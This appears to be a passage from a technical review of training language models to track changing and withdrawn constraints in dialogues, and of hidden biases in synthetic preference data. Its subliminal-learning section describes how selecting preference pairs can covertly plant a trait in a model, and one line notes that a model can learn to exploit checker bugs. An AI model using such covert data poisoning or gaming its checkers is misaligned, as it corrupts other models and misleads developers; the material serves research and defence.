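A program, not a model, plays the user in these dialogues. It chooses the changes and writes each user message from templates, adding a short task for the assistant. A dialogue has four to eight turns, with at most three constraints in force at a time and at least one amendment or withdrawal. Half of the dialogues include a digression, after which the user returns to the task. Because the program makes every change, it always has a record of which constraints are in force. Each of the 18 constraint types has a checker, and six of the types appear only in the tests.

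The relapse rate is the share of withdrawn or replaced constraints that a reply still satisfies. For example, if Marco asks for a pesto recipe in capital letters and later says that the capitals are no longer necessary, the assistant has relapsed if its next reply is still in capitals. The rate excludes constraints that ordinary replies often satisfy by chance, such as a ban on the word "very". Most replies don't contain that word anyway, so its absence doesn't show that the assistant is still obeying the ban. The capitals constraint is included because few replies are in capitals by accident.

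The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

1. **Learning the skills.** SFT on about 9,200 examples taught the model to follow constraints in single requests, to list which constraints in a dialogue were active or withdrawn, and to write a reply when given such a list. The target replies were Llama's own, selected by the checkers.
2. **Self-training.** The model wrote a list and a reply for each turn of new dialogues. The researchers kept a turn only if the list was exactly right and the reply met every active constraint and did not relapse. They then ran SFT on the 9,920 turns that passed.
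3. **Preference pairs.** The model wrote replies to more dialogues. In about 70% of the pairs, the rejected reply obeyed a withdrawn constraint. In the rest, it broke an active one. The chosen reply always passed every check. DPO on 931 pairs took 17 minutes on two A100 graphics processors.

The main test had 300 new dialogues using all 18 constraint types. A conversation is successful if every reply meets all the active constraints and the assistant never relapses.

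| Llama 3.1 8B | Active constraints met | Withdrawn constraints still obeyed | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| After self-training | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| After preference pairs | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
| As released, with the active constraints repeated every turn | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |

Self-training nearly doubled the relapse rate, even though the filter had removed every relapse it could detect from the training data. In dialogues with familiar constraint types, the model correctly listed all active and withdrawn constraints in 92% of turns, then often obeyed a withdrawn one anyway. One possible reason is that SFT never shows the model a relapse as something to avoid. Getting better at following constraints may also make old ones harder to drop, since SFT on single requests alone raised the relapse rate to 16.4%.

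The reduction in relapse depended on which reply in each pair was marked as chosen. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies in half of the pairs, relapse stayed at 24.2%, so extra training alone did not reduce it. Training only on pairs about active constraints raised relapse to 28.4%, training only on pairs about relapse lowered it to 14.2%, and training on the mixture lowered it to 9.4%.

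In a second Llama run, self-training raised relapse from 12.4% to 26.3% and the pairs then lowered it to 9.7%, although the improvement over the released model was within the margin of error. With Qwen 2.5 7B, self-training barely changed relapse, from 23.0% to 22.0%, and the pairs lowered it to 14.4%. The pairs' advantage over self-training is therefore well supported, but their advantage over the released Llama is less certain.

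The method in the last row of the table is a serious alternative to training. It does require a correct list of the active constraints, which the program supplied in this test. The list should contain only those constraints. When the researchers also listed the withdrawn ones, with an instruction not to follow them, the relapse rate jumped to 38.0%.

### What the specialized training cost

Llama got worse at other kinds of instruction following. Its strict IFEval score fell from 72.5 to 66.0, although the researchers had aimed to lose no more than 2 points. On the third turn of Multi-IF, where constraints accumulate but the user never withdraws any, its score fell from 40.0 to 33.6.

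Most of this damage happened before the preference stage, as the scores had already fallen to 66.7 and 35.1 after self-training. Huang and colleagues' SFT runs show a similar loss, and Graf and colleagues found that adding conversations lowered IFEval scores with SFT but not with DPO. No *StateWise* run applied the preference pairs directly to the released model. Doing so might have avoided much of the loss.

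The researchers tried to recover the lost ability by averaging the weights of the released and trained models:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{released}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{released}})$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, halfway between the two, IFEval recovered to 70.6 and Multi-IF to 40.7. But relapse rose to 15.2%, which erased the main benefit of the pairs. The share of successful conversations still reached 41.3%, the highest of any version, because the averaged model met more of the active constraints. Which version is better depends on how much it matters when an assistant obeys a rule the user has withdrawn. Mixing ordinary instruction data into training might reduce the drop in IFEval and Multi-IF scores, but the researchers did not test this.

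### Using the labels as a reward

DPO learns from a fixed set of replies. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new ones, so the labels apply to mistakes it is making now. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes $G$ replies to the same prompt, each reply $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

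where std is the standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. Suppose the cooking assistant writes 16 replies, and the 4 that meet every constraint get a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The successful replies have an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

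An all-or-nothing reward is hard to use with long lists of constraints. If the model has an independent 60% chance of meeting each constraint, the chance that at least one of 16 replies meets them all is 98% with three constraints, but only 15% with nine. Partial credit may be better for Huang and colleagues' system prompts, which have 6 to 12 constraints.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO using the same prompts, constraints and checkers. It tested the trained models on IFBench, a benchmark of 58 constraint types that were not in the training data. Starting from an SFT model, GRPO scored 28.6 and DPO 25.2. Starting from a model that had already had preference training, GRPO scored only slightly higher than DPO, 30.6 to 29.3. DPO trained on pairs of replies from five other models, while GRPO trained on the model's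 own replies, and this difference may explain some of GRPO's advantage. The training data consisted of single requests, so the result may not carry over to dialogues.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports another comparison, made during the development of an open Swiss model. It started from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model whose training data included 30,000 simulated dialogues. For each dialogue, one model planned the user's messages and hid a test in them, such as an early detail that the assistant would need later. The same model then played the assistant, and the researchers kept only dialogues in which a second model judged that the assistant had passed.

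| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO, fixed pairs from other models | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| DPO, new pairs from the model's own replies | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then DPO with new pairs | 89.6 | 84.5 |

DPO with new pairs did about as well as reinforcement learning, even though its judge model scored only general helpfulness and no program checked the constraints. So the age and origin of the replies may matter more than the choice between the two methods. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the reinforcement learning data also included maths and code, and the two DPO runs used different judges. But it suggests that a developer using constraint reversal should try sampling and labelling new replies as the model improves, which Huang and colleagues mention as future work.

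Reinforcement learning can also discourage relapse directly. Yang generated dialogues of 30 turns with three agents: a user, an assistant and one that tracked the constraints. After filtering, 12,900 turns remained. The target model first learned through SFT to list the current constraints before answering, then trained with GRPO. The main part of its reward was

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i\in S} w_i} - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{j\in L} w_j\,\mathbb{1}[v_j \ge 0.75]}{\sum_{j\in L} w_j}$$

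- $S$ is the set of constraints in force, and $L$ the set of lapsed ones that a reply could visibly obey.
- $v$ is the checker's or judge's score for one constraint, from 0 to 1.
- $w$ is the constraint's weight, which is higher for constraints that the user has just changed.
- $\mathbb{1}[v_j \ge 0.75]$ is 1 if the reply still clearly follows lapsed constraint $j$, and 0 otherwise.
- $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for following lapsed constraints.

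The first term gives partial credit for following current constraints, and the second has the same purpose as the relapse pairs in *StateWise*. Yang tested the models on SEQUOR, the benchmark with long conversations. Over the first 30 turns, the share of replies meeting every constraint fell by 32.5 percentage points for the released Qwen3-32B and by 3.0 for the trained version. This is much better evidence of lasting compliance with constraints than Huang and colleagues' results, perhaps because the training dialogues were six times as long. Yang did not test SFT and reinforcement learning separately, so either could be responsible for the improvement.

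The method did less well on MultiChallenge, a benchmark that tests whether a model retains instructions, uses earlier details, keeps track of edits and stays consistent with itself. Yang's model scored 50.9, while a version of the same Qwen model trained on complex single instructions scored 57.8. Training on withdrawn constraints may have helped less here because MultiChallenge does not include them.

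Companies are using similar training for new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a simulated user introduces, activates or revises instructions during a conversation, and the model is rewarded for following those still active at the end.

### A user model that tries to make the assistant fail

*Rufus-Air*, Amazon's recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter open model, uses an adversarial simulated user. A teacher model plans the conversation so that the assistant is likely to fail. It keeps adding instructions, revises earlier ones and introduces distractions. In some conversations it also challenges a system prompt that the assistant should keep following.

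Several open models play the assistant, one per conversation, so that the data doesn't reflect just one model's style. The target model then writes only the reply to the user's final message. Each conversation has a list of rubrics for that reply. A program checks the mechanical ones, and a judge model assesses the rest, such as whether a recipe avoids shellfish because the user mentioned an allergy in the first turn.

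The researchers removed very long conversations and some where the right answer was to refuse, since too many of these could teach the model to refuse too often. They also dropped conversations that the teacher failed in all four attempts or that the target model passed more than 80% of the time. This left 13,000 conversations, averaging 6.1 turns and 2.7 rubrics each.

A reply earns a reward only if it meets every rubric. With so few rubrics, enough replies earn the reward for training to work. Training used GRPO for 90 steps, each with 256 prompts and 16 replies per prompt. The training data combined the conversations with 14,000 single requests, each with two to six checkable constraints.

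| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 87.6 | 86.4 |

The gain of 24.7 points on MultiChallenge is large, and the model's reasoning didn't noticeably suffer. But nobody knows how much of the gain came from the conversations, because the researchers always trained on them together with the single requests. The model's MultiChallenge score rose further, to 65.8, after four more stages of training on tool use, coding, search and general reply quality. Differences in testing may explain some of this, but the rise suggests that a model can improve on this benchmark without more practice on adversarial dialogues. *Apertus 1.5* offers similar evidence, since its reinforcement learning used single requests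 for instruction following and still raised Multi-IF by 9 points.

The same instruction-following stage also produced larger gains after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems than directly after SFT, perhaps because working out which constraints apply is partly a reasoning task. The difference was largest on AdvancedIF, which has the most complex instructions.

The researchers also found that it was better to leave out optional rubrics. When they included rubrics for desirable but unnecessary qualities, with about ten rubrics per conversation, the model began writing long, repetitive replies covering anything a rubric might mention. The model isn't shown the rubrics, so including more material can improve its chances of meeting them. With only the necessary rubrics, average response length fell from about 5,400 tokens (pieces of words) to 3,600 during training. Huang and colleagues'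 constraints are less likely to cause this problem because they are given to the model in the system prompt.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test should include constraint types that are missing from the training data. Pyatkin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model scored 81.1 on IFEval but only 25.5 on IFBench. IFEval has just 25 constraint types, and many developers train on those same types. It is also useful to test values outside the training range. In one experiment, models trained on one range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training had covered 1 to 20.

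For constraints that programs can't check, the judge should be unrelated to the teacher model, since it might otherwise favour the teacher's habits. The same judge should also score every model in a comparison. In Xu and colleagues' tests on ComplexIF, replacing the judge hardly affected the ranking but changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points, which is as large as many of the gains from training. Training and testing should use separately written checkers, as Yang's did, because a model can learn to exploit a bug in a checker, and using the same checker in the test would then inflate its score.

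Single requests and general ability need their own tests. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the Tülu model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the overall quality of replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. For example, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word may follow that rule but write an unusable recipe.

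The methods also need equal data budgets, which can be measured in several ways. Huang and colleagues matched the number of pairs, but they had to sample extra replies to make enough DPO pairs. Matching the number of sampled replies would show which method makes better use of them. A comparison with reinforcement learning should match total computing time too, because generating new replies throughout training takes a lot of computation.

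Detecting small differences between methods requires large tests and repeated training runs. With 300 conversations and a success rate around 35%, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take roughly 2,200 conversations. Testing on more conversations doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so each method should be trained at least three times.

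None of these experiments compares SFT, preference training and GRPO on the same simulated dialogues. A developer could do this with one released model and one set of dialogues. The model would sample replies to every user message, and the same checkers and judge would label them. The developer would then train one copy of the model by SFT on the best replies, another on preference pairs and a third by GRPO. Training a fourth copy on preference pairs made from single requests with the same constraints would show whether the conversations were worth generating.

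## Finding bias in synthetic preference data

A model trained with DPO can get better at following constraints while also picking up unintended habits. Most accidental differences between chosen and rejected replies cancel out over thousands of pairs. A bias is a difference that recurs across the dataset and that the developer didn't intend to teach.

Length is an easy example. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs in which exactly one of the two replies ends with a question, as the system prompt requires. The developer ranked the replies by total score, so the reply with the question won 80 pairs and lost 20, in which it did worse on other constraints. The longer reply won 90. If length and the question are independent, the pairs divide like this:

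| | Longer reply chosen | Shorter reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with a question chosen | 72 | 8 |
| Reply without a question chosen | 18 | 2 |

In 26 of the pairs (the 18 and the 8), the reply with the question is the shorter one, and it lost in 18 of them. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's preferences match these frequencies, so a model that fits the data well will have a 69% probability (18/26) of preferring a long reply that breaks the rule to a short one that follows it. A model that learned only "longer is better" could lower the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33, while one that learned only the rule about questions would get no lower than 0.50.

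Better labels help only partly. Even if the reply with the question won all 100 pairs, the longer reply could still win 90 of them, so early in training the model could lower its loss by learning to favor either questions or length.

The mirror pairs that Huang and colleagues make by reversing constraints protect against this unusually well, while ordinary DPO pairs lack this protection. Each reply is chosen once and rejected once, so across the complete set, the chosen and rejected replies match exactly in length, tone, layout and anything else that depends only on the reply. A developer loses this protection by keeping only one of the two pairs, whether to shrink the dataset or because choosing the other reply would break a safety rule.

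### Longer replies tend to win

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's open models, gives two reasons why chosen replies are often longer than rejected ones. Judge models tend to rate replies with more information as more helpful. And when developers take chosen replies from a large model and rejected ones from a small model, as Geng and colleagues did, the large model usually writes more. The chosen reply was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model judged, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs based on model size.

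The Olmo team therefore kept only chat and multi-turn pairs whose replies differed in length by at most 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. The multi-turn pairs came from 10,000 conversations, half self-play dialogues and half stacked requests, and the two versions of a conversation in each pair differed only in the last turn.

The filter made replies much shorter, and the team's own testers almost always preferred the more concise model. Scores fell on AIME and MATH, two maths tests on which long replies help. But reinforcement learning was then steadier and produced a better model than it did when starting from the unfiltered version. The team suspects that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000-token limit on replies at that stage. This is encouraging, but the team describes the filter's effects mostly in words, so it's hard to judge how large the benefit was.

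A constraint pipeline probably needs a stricter filter. The cooking assistant may use only 120 words, so a difference of 75 words is more than half the limit. The filter also restricts only the size of the difference, not which reply is longer, so if the chosen reply is 80 tokens longer in 90% of the pairs, all of those pairs pass and the bias remains.

A developer can test for length bias by counting how often the longer reply wins. They should count separately for system prompts with a word limit, where the shorter reply often deserves to win. After training, it also helps to compare reply lengths on prompts with no limit, because reinforcement learning can make replies longer even without preference pairs, as it did with the optional rubrics in *Rufus-Air*.

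The remedy is to discard pairs until the longer reply wins about half the time. In the example above, this would leave only 20 of the 100 pairs. Keeping both mirror pairs avoids the loss.

### Judges that favour their own writing

A judge model may also be too generous to replies that it wrote itself, which researchers call self-preference. It is hard to measure because the judge's own replies may really be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, got around this by using constraints that a program can check. They took replies that had failed a constraint and counted how often each judge passed them anyway:

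$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A judge that passes 13% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.3. The ratio is 1 if the judge is equally lenient towards its own failures and other models'.

On IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically clear for only two, including Qwen3 235B at 1.30. The effect was larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each test counted as a constraint. GPT-5's ratio there was 20, but it judged 97% of the tests correctly, so the ratio is based on few errors.

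Asking the judge for a separate verdict on each constraint produced much less self-preference than asking it to pick the better of two replies, which favours constraint labels. Judging constraints one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than judging the whole list at once, but the extra accuracy that separate calls usually bring outweighs this small increase. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and it needs five times as many verdicts.

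Judges can also favor replies from models related to them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a comparison of medical answers, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. Removing the written criteria hardly changed this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also reports that judges favor related models, on panels where no judge sees its own output.

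In Huang and colleagues' pipeline, self-preference is most likely to affect the conversation histories, where GPT-4o-mini judged its own replies. This bias could let more rule-breaking replies into the SFT data. The preference pairs are less prone to it because Llama wrote both replies.

To test a judge model for bias, a developer can collect 200 of the judge's own replies and 200 replies by unrelated models, all of which a checker has failed, then compare how many of each the judge passes. These samples are large enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. If the judge is biased, a model from another company can judge the conversation histories instead. The developer must then pay for a second model and audit its labels by hand, and the new judge may be less accurate overall.

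### Judges that favour their students

A judge can also favour a model trained on data the judge generated. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines this bias as an inflated score that arises because the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other through fine-tuning or training on its output, or they may belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

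In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a student model on each set of answers, starting from versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B that had never had instruction training. The teachers then acted as judges and compared the students' replies on two benchmarks of general requests. Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. The leakage score for two teachers is

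$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-a_i}{a_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-a_j}{a_j}\right), \qquad a_i=\frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2}, \qquad a_j=\frac{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that student only 38%, the score is 24%. This is about what happened with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

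| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The bias was therefore almost as strong after an extra generation of training. But it doesn't appear with every pair of models. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero for both student models.

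Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the replies in a neutral style before judging, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The effect doesn't appear to depend on judges recognizing their own students' replies, since they did so only at about chance level. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' replies apart was right 82% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognizes a reply is therefore a poor test for this bias.

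Leakage depends a lot on the training method. It was 5.2% with DPO, where the teachers only picked the better of two replies, and 23.6% with SFT on text they had written. Huang and colleagues' preference pairs resemble the DPO case, since GPT-4o-mini supplied only the verdicts. SysBench's usual judge is GPT-4o, which is closely related to GPT-4o-mini, so a little of the improvement there could come from leakage. Leakage probably doesn't explain why reversal beat DPO, since both relied on the same judge's labels. It can't affect Multi-IF scores, because programs check the replies.

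Someone who uses GPT-4o-mini to write the roles, dialogues and labels, and to test an SFT model, has much more reason to worry about bias. The simplest check is to have an unrelated judge score the model before and after training. If the improvement is much smaller under that judge, the original judge was probably biased.

Li and colleagues also tried to correct a biased judge, GPT-4, using pairs that people had already judged. GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student more often than it wrongly favoured the other model, by 17.8 points. Adding an instruction to the prompt didn't reduce this gap (18.3 points), and neither did rewriting the replies (18.7), although rewriting had helped in the earlier experiment. Calibrating the scores on a separate set of labelled examples reduced the gap to 7.3, but people have to label those examples. Using an unrelated judge is usually simpler, although nobody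 outside a company can be sure whose output its models learned from.

### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that mixing replies from several models in preference pairs can make the trained model less safe, even though it may look like a good way to avoid one model's habits. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 safety-related prompts each time but replies from different sources. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies. The table gives the share of requests whose replies got the most harmful rating.

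| Target model | GPT-4o's reply chosen, own reply rejected | Best and worst from 11 models | Best and worst of its own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

The first column exaggerates the damage from using other models, because GPT-4o's reply automatically counted as the better one, even if the target model had refused the request properly. The other two columns can be compared fairly, since a reward model ranked the replies in both, and there the target model's own replies did better by 2 to 15 points. With 100 requests per model, the smallest differences mean little individually, but the target model's own replies did better in all six comparisons. On general tests such as MMLU, the source of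 the replies made hardly any difference.

The proposed explanation is that the models learned to recognize a style. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen replies, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected replies almost perfectly. A model can fit such pairs by imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes a reply safe. The safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that were very hard to separate probably gave the models too little to learn from.

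There is evidence that separable pairs are dangerous, but nobody has established which features of style are to blame. Wang and colleagues tried three corrections on pairs that matched a reply from the original dataset with one from the target model. The rate of harmful replies was 51% before any correction, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched how relevant the replies were to the request.

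Using several models can also be reasonable. The Olmo team first had a judge rank replies from a pool of mostly strong models, but this did no better than their old data, averaging 55.4 on nine benchmarks compared with 55.5. Including weak models in the pool and always rejecting the worst reply raised the average to 57.4. Pairing replies from Qwen3 32B with replies from Qwen3 0.6B gave 57.6, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

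This didn't ruin safety, either. The safety score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model went from 89.5 before DPO to 89.9 after it, while the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. One possible reason for the milder effect is that about a tenth of the prompts concerned safety. Another is that Olmo's rejected replies came from other models. The worst results in *More is Less* came from always rejecting the target model's own replies, which would have pushed it away from its good refusals as well as its bad answers.

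For SFT, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that using more varied source models somewhat reduced a fine-tuned judge's bias toward its own writing. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored its own news summaries 0.26 higher than other summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on replies from one model reduced this gap to 0.19, replies from four models to 0.16, and replies written by people to about zero. Mixing replies from several small source models also seemed to reduce the risk of harmful replies, but when the model being fine-tuned was Llama 3.1 70B, mixtures from larger source models made harmful replies more common.

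A linear classifier that predicts which replies were chosen, without access to their prompts, is also a good test for a constraint pipeline. If it is nearly always right, the developer should find out what it relies on before training a model on the data. On a complete set of mirror pairs, its accuracy cannot exceed 50%, because every reply is chosen as often as it is rejected.

The remedy is to have the target model write both replies, as Huang and colleagues do. This limits the pairs to things the target model can already do at least sometimes. If the target model needs replies from a stronger model to learn a hard constraint, those replies should sometimes lose, so that the winner depends on the constraint labels and not on which model wrote the reply. The developer then has to pay for extra replies from the stronger model and label them all.

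### Traits that the data never mentions

Researchers can check the text for biases in length and style. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can also pass on traits that readers can't detect in the text, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they made a language model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the remaining data, that copy also came to prefer owls.

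Cloud and colleagues' theory and failed attempts with other models suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this is not necessary, though it helps a great deal. They used small models that had not been trained to chat, most with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the trained students preferred the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. In those students, the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students showed a preference stronger than any comparison student's, and the probability typically rose by 0.8 points in that group.

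Surprisingly, much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies, keeping nothing else about the lists. In the Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect.

Preference data may also let a biased judge pass on a trait without writing any of the responses. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased Qwen 2.5 7B write five lists of numbers per prompt and used a second copy as the judge. They measured how much more probable each list became under the judge when they told it that it loved cats, then marked the list with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected. After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points above that of a control model. Swapping the chosen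 and rejected lists put it 7.9 points below the control. The result was similar for lions, but there was hardly any effect for pandas.

The judge in that experiment did not state its verdicts in words. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked it which of two lists it preferred, the effect was weaker and often went in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues' judge has to explain whether a reply meets a named constraint, which leaves even less room for a hidden preference for cats to affect its verdict.

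Reinforcement learning can transfer traits in the same way. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) rewarded small models for writing invented syllables or numbers to which a biased judge model assigned high probability. The judge's preference for an animal transferred to the student in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, about a 7% change in the relative probability of two animals' names, and the students' answers barely changed. Judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive replies did affect the answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family.

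That would make an unrelated judge a complete remedy, except that choosing which pairs to keep can also plant a trait, and this works across families. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait, such as answering in Spanish. For each prompt $p$ with chosen reply $r^+$ and rejected reply $r^-$, they compute

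$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(r^+\mid s,p)}{P(r^+\mid p)} - \log\frac{P(r^-\mid s,p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}$$

This value is positive when the system prompt favours the chosen reply more than the rejected one. Training uses only the pairs with the highest values. The resulting model answers in Spanish, although the dataset contains no Spanish.

Each pair leans toward the trait only very slightly, but the leanings add up. If 10,000 pairs each lean one way or the other at random, the surplus on one side is typically around 100. If selection makes 55% of them lean the same way, the surplus is 1,000. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that a selected subset strengthens the trait more than a random subset of the same data. The selection needn't be drastic. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which uses this method to plant a love of owls in a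 billion-parameter model, keeps every pair with a positive score in the smaller OpenAssistant dataset and the top 5% of such pairs in the much larger Stack Exchange dataset.

In these experiments, someone chose the pairs with the trait in mind. A filter for constraint labels is unlikely to select for a trait by accident, and complete mirror pairs should cancel most of any bias. The risk is greater with a preference dataset from an unknown source, or with a method like Cheng and colleagues' *SPaR*, where one copy of a model judges another's replies, although that judge at least writes out its verdicts.

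A developer who suspects a particular trait can also test for it with the formula for $\Delta$, which takes four probability calculations per pair. The average $\Delta$ should be close to the average for a random sample of comparable pairs. For traits nobody has thought of, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes SALVE, which searches for a system prompt that reflects what a model would learn from the data. SALVE recovered the planted traits from selected preference data, and the researchers ran it on random subsets as a control.

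Using a judge from a different family than the target model stops the bias from passing through the labels, but it requires a second model. For data from an outside source, the safest remedy is to discard the labels and the selection, then sample new replies to a broad set of the original prompts and label them again. This takes nearly as much work as building the pairs from scratch, so it makes sense to run the tests first.

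## Keeping the data varied

A dataset can be free of bias and still be repetitive. Marco and a Norwegian fisherman could ask about different dinners in the same polite, three-sentence messages. Using thousands of roles mostly varies the topics. The constraints, the users' behaviour and the wording can each stay monotonous, so a developer has to measure the variety of each separately.

### A measure for each kind of variety

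A developer can measure how varied the topics are with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 if the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The spread of a dataset is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of texts. If two opening messages about pesto have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to a message about tax returns, the average is 0.4 and the spread is 0.6.

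For constraints, the usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of constraints that belong to type $i$. The cooking assistant has two format constraints, two behaviour constraints, one content constraint and one style constraint, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. Since $2^{1.92}$ is about 3.8, its constraints are as varied as 3.8 equally common types would be. Across a whole dataset, it's best to count only the constraints that applied. Entropy also can't reveal that every word limit in the data is 120 words, so the numbers inside the constraints need their own count.

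Simulated users' behaviour needs to be compared with that of real users, since a simulated user who complained at random would look very varied without being realistic. A judge model can label what each message does, so that the share of messages with each label can be compared between the two groups. Suppose real users ask something new in 50% of their messages, correct the assistant in 30% and complain in 20%, while simulated users do these things in 80%, 20% and 0%. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share for each label, which is 50% + 20% + 0% = 70%.

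Distinct-2 is a simple measure of how varied the wording is. It divides the number of different two-word sequences in a sample by the total number. "First, stay calm and write it down" and "First, stay calm and call your boss" together contain 12 two-word sequences, 9 of them different, so they score 75%. The score falls as a sample grows, so any comparison needs samples of equal length. Each sample should also mix replies from many assistants, because the assistant Blame Shifter Master is required to say "First, stay calm".

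These measures can give different results. Schaffelder and Gatt compared human answers to general questions with answers from twelve models. The embedding spread was almost the same, 0.97 for people and 0.95 for models. But people scored 89 out of 100 and the models around 80 on a measure of varied wording, which is higher when answers share fewer phrases. The models' answers were three times as long, which may explain some of the repetition.

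### What personas add

Huang and colleagues argue that different combinations of users and assistants can, in theory, produce entirely distinct conversations. There are enough combinations, since 2,500 users and 2,500 assistants make 6.25 million pairs. But GPT-4o-mini writes every profile and both sides of every dialogue, and the paper's experiments measure instruction following, not variety.

The real material at the start of the pipeline probably accounts for much of the variety in the data. When Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random persona 10,000 times in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), it produced only about 255 first names, 74 cities and 38 occupations. Huang and colleagues avoid this kind of repetition by starting from Persona Hub and descriptions of real chatbots, so their topics should vary a lot.

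Personas do less to vary wording. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* that synthetic prompts were significantly less diverse than ones written by people. Giving a model a persona made the vocabulary of its replies more varied, especially with larger models, but a detailed persona helped no more than a brief one. Expanding a one-sentence persona into Marco's full biography may therefore add very little variety in wording, though it gives the simulated user more to talk about.

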